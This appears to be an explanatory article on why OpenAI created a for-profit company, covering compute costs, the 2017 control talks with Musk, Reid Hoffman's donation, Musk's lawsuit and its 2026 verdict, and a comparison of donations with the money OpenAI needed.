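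Hoffman's donation could also have made it easier for the founders to refuse Musk's proposal to attach OpenAI to Tesla, a possibility that Rivlin does not mention. OpenAI says the proposal would have brought a billion-dollar budget right away, and the founders were almost out of cash. If they knew another donor would help, they would have had less reason to accept. Hoffman's money might then have affected who controlled the future company, even though the for-profit was not his idea.

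### The cost of compute

The best evidence that compute drove the change is a set of emails OpenAI published in December 2024. OpenAI chose which emails to release while it was fighting Musk's lawsuit, but the founders wrote them in 2017 and 2018. The judge also treated as undisputed that the founders grew more worried in 2017 that they would need more capital than donors would give.

In June 2017 Sutskever, the chief scientist, told Musk that researchers had learned to run a single experiment across hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, so a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware to compete. A month later Sutskever proposed expanding from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $18 million over the next year. He believed AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion in hardware.

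#### The 2017 talks

The founders soon began to discuss a new structure. On 13 July Brockman recorded Musk's view that a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Eight days later Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and then become a for-profit working on both research and hardware. In August an OpenAI system beat top players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches. Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

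The talks broke down over control. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, reported that Musk was "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the company. He also wanted to be chief executive. In a September email he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", although he expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew. On 15 September Jared Birchall, on Musk's instructions, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as OpenAI's proposed new form.

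Five days later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He ended the talks within minutes and told them to leave or continue as a nonprofit. At trial Musk gave a different account of their motives, testifying that the others wanted a for-profit in which they had "as much shareholder ownership as possible", according to Bloomberg. The judge's order records that he insisted throughout the talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

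Altman and Brockman assured Musk that they would keep the nonprofit, but Brockman still wanted a benefit corporation. "We truly want the b-corp," he wrote in his private notes in November, though he added that it was "not super clear how we get there". In January 2018 he told Musk that potential backers had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". By then, Altman was working on a way to raise money from investors without a public offering.

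#### "Billions per year"

On 17 December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". Musk replied nine days later that even several hundred million dollars would be too little. He wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Musk's message cannot have prompted the new company, because Altman had sent him draft terms for OpenAI LP on 31 August and OpenAI had formed the partnership in September. But it shows that Musk, who later sued over the for-profit, agreed that OpenAI needed far more money than it had raised from donors.

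Semafor's 2023 account gives the same explanation and adds that costs looked even higher after OpenAI turned to the transformer, an AI model design that Google researchers published in 2017. Rivlin largely agrees, writing that money "continued to be an issue" despite Hoffman's help. The first two positions therefore differ mostly on how much credit Hoffman deserves for keeping OpenAI going until 2019.

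OpenAI sought investors because it needed compute, but there were other reasons to want a for-profit. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay, and a company could offer them a share of future profits. The founders may also have wanted to become rich. In his private notes, Brockman asked "What will take me to $1B?" in September 2017, and in November he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

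### Musk's lawsuit

Musk objected to the change itself, whatever had prompted it. "It's not OK to steal a charity," he testified, according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). His lawyer Steven Molo argued that Musk's $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, which meant OpenAI had to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. Molo also argued that the for-profit pivot broke that trust, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

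The argument is strongest for the work donors had already funded. After creating OpenAI LP, the charity moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit side, according to FindLaw's copy of the order. Work that donors had funded as charity became the basis of a business that could make money for investors.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had raised the same concern a year before the change. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft he planned to launch a commercial venture selling AI training hardware and services. Scott wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew. He could not imagine that they had funded open research so that OpenAI could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back". Hoffman was then a large donor to OpenAI and a Microsoft director. Scott did not name any donors, and it is unclear whether Hoffman knew of the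 plan.

Musk's legal position was weaker. Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he acknowledged having no contract that set the terms of his donation. Samuel Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Lichtenberg that donors who dislike how a charity uses their money can generally only stop giving, unless the charity lied to get the gift. He also pointed out that OpenAI's charity still existed and shared in the company's gains.

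#### What the case left out

The lawsuit did not address whether OpenAI had misused Hoffman's gifts. The trust claim rested on Musk's donations, which Altman put at 28% of the charity's funding from 2015 to 2020, according to California Insider's *Closing arguments in high-stakes OpenAI trial focus on reputation, character*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's analysis of that claim considered only whether Musk had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source. Hoffman's foundation appeared in the trial evidence as a major donor, but the jury did not have to decide what OpenAI owed the foundation.

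Hoffman has defended OpenAI's use of a for-profit structure. At a conference in April 2025, he said that adopting one was "in fact, them pursuing their mission", according to *Reid Hoffman* (Jones, 2025). He argued that a public benefit corporation lets directors put the mission ahead of profit. He also argued that Musk had a "complete lack of credibility" because Musk ran a competing for-profit AI company.

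Hoffman was talking about OpenAI's planned conversion in 2025, not the 2019 capped-profit company, in which his foundation had invested. His remarks suggest that he did not feel cheated as a donor, but they do not show what he expected when he gave the money. That same week, a group of former OpenAI employees and legal experts wrote to two state attorneys general to oppose OpenAI's conversion, arguing that "building AGI is not its mission".

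#### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims. It did not rule on their merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but DW reports that the judge accepted its unanimous finding and dismissed the claims. The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI was entitled to build a company on charitable donations.

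Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, calling the result a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact. On 26 May, Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal, but no later report confirms that they filed it. On 1 July, the judge appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust and other remaining claims, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026).

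### Would OpenAI have run out of cash?

OpenAI started 2018 with enough cash to last between seven weeks and three months, so it needed new money by spring. It had possible sources besides Hoffman. An unnamed donor had already pledged $20 million, and OpenAI announced six new donors in February.

If Hoffman paid $10 million in 2018, other donors gave about $40 million that year, almost twice the roughly $20 million OpenAI spent on pay, rent and its other itemized costs. Without Hoffman's money, OpenAI could probably have kept its staff by cutting back on compute.

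OpenAI's risk of running out of cash in 2018 depended on when donations arrived. If most of the $40 million arrived late in the year, Hoffman's money may have prevented a missed payroll in the spring. If the $20 million pledge arrived in January, his gift mainly let OpenAI keep growing. OpenAI's monthly cash balances for the first half of 2018, with the date of each large donation, would show whether it needed his money to make payroll.

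By December, OpenAI no longer depended on Hoffman's donation. Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for two years. Two more years at the 2018 rate of spending would have cost about $103 million, and the charity had only $18.9 million in cash, so Altman was probably counting money that investors had promised to the new partnership. He may also have been too optimistic.

### Did the plan come before the gift?

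Brockman proposed a for-profit on 21 July 2017. Rivlin and OpenAI disagree about when Hoffman made his extra donation, but both describe it as a response to the loss of Musk's money. So on either account, the idea of a for-profit came before the donation.

The decision to create this particular company came later, in 2018, according to OpenAI's October 2025 request for a ruling without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). Hoffman's donation may have given Altman several more months to design a company that the charity would control. If so, the gift helped make the plan possible but was not the reason for it. There is no evidence that Hoffman made a for-profit structure a condition of his donation.

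Hoffman had a better opportunity to influence the terms as a lead investor. OpenAI negotiated the profit cap with its investors, and he could have asked for changes before he signed. Any such influence would have come from his foundation's investment, not his donation.

It is harder to tell whether Hoffman helped the founders refuse Musk. They rejected Musk's terms in September 2017 and the Tesla merger early in 2018. If Hoffman had promised money by then, they would have known they had another backer. In Rivlin's account, he promised the $10 million only after Musk had walked away. If so, that promise could not have influenced either decision. A dated gift agreement would show which account is right and whether Hoffman attached any conditions. The minutes of the board's vote to approve OpenAI LP would show what alternatives the directors considered and whether Hoffman took part.

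### Could donations have covered the cost?

Donors could have kept a research laboratory going, but they were never likely to pay for the one that OpenAI's founders wanted to build.

| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Hoffman's reported commitment |
| $17–18 million | Sutskever's 2017 estimate for expanding to 5,000 GPUs, first year |
| $49.9 million | All donations to OpenAI in 2018 |
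| $133.2 million | All donations to OpenAI, 2016–2020 |
| $1 billion | Microsoft's investment in July 2019 |
| Less than $10 billion | Sutskever's 2017 upper limit for the hardware needed to build AGI |

Hoffman's $10 million would have paid for just over half of the first year's GPU expansion. If the hardware bill had reached Sutskever's limit of $10 billion, all the money in Hoffman's foundation would have covered only about 8% of it. Microsoft invested 7.5 times as much in 2019 as all donors gave from 2016 to 2020. In return, it received rights to up to $20 billion in profits, according to FindLaw's copy of the order. TechYes reported a much higher figure of $500 billion.

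How much money OpenAI needed depended on its goal. If donors had paid the full $1 billion announced in 2015, OpenAI could have kept spending at its 2018 rate for about 19 years. It could have stayed a charity and worked on research that needed less compute, but its founders wanted to compete with Google to build AGI. Donations were not enough for that goal, and Hoffman's $10 million was too small to change that.

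OpenAI asserts in its 2025 request to the court that it was clear by 2017 that donations alone could not raise enough money, but the public copy has the next lines blacked out, along with what appears to be a breakdown of the $133.2 million by donor. An unredacted copy might show how much Hoffman gave. The budgets and fundraising forecasts that the board saw in 2018 would show how far short the founders expected donations to fall, and whether they ever estimated the cost of a smaller OpenAI that could have remained a charity.
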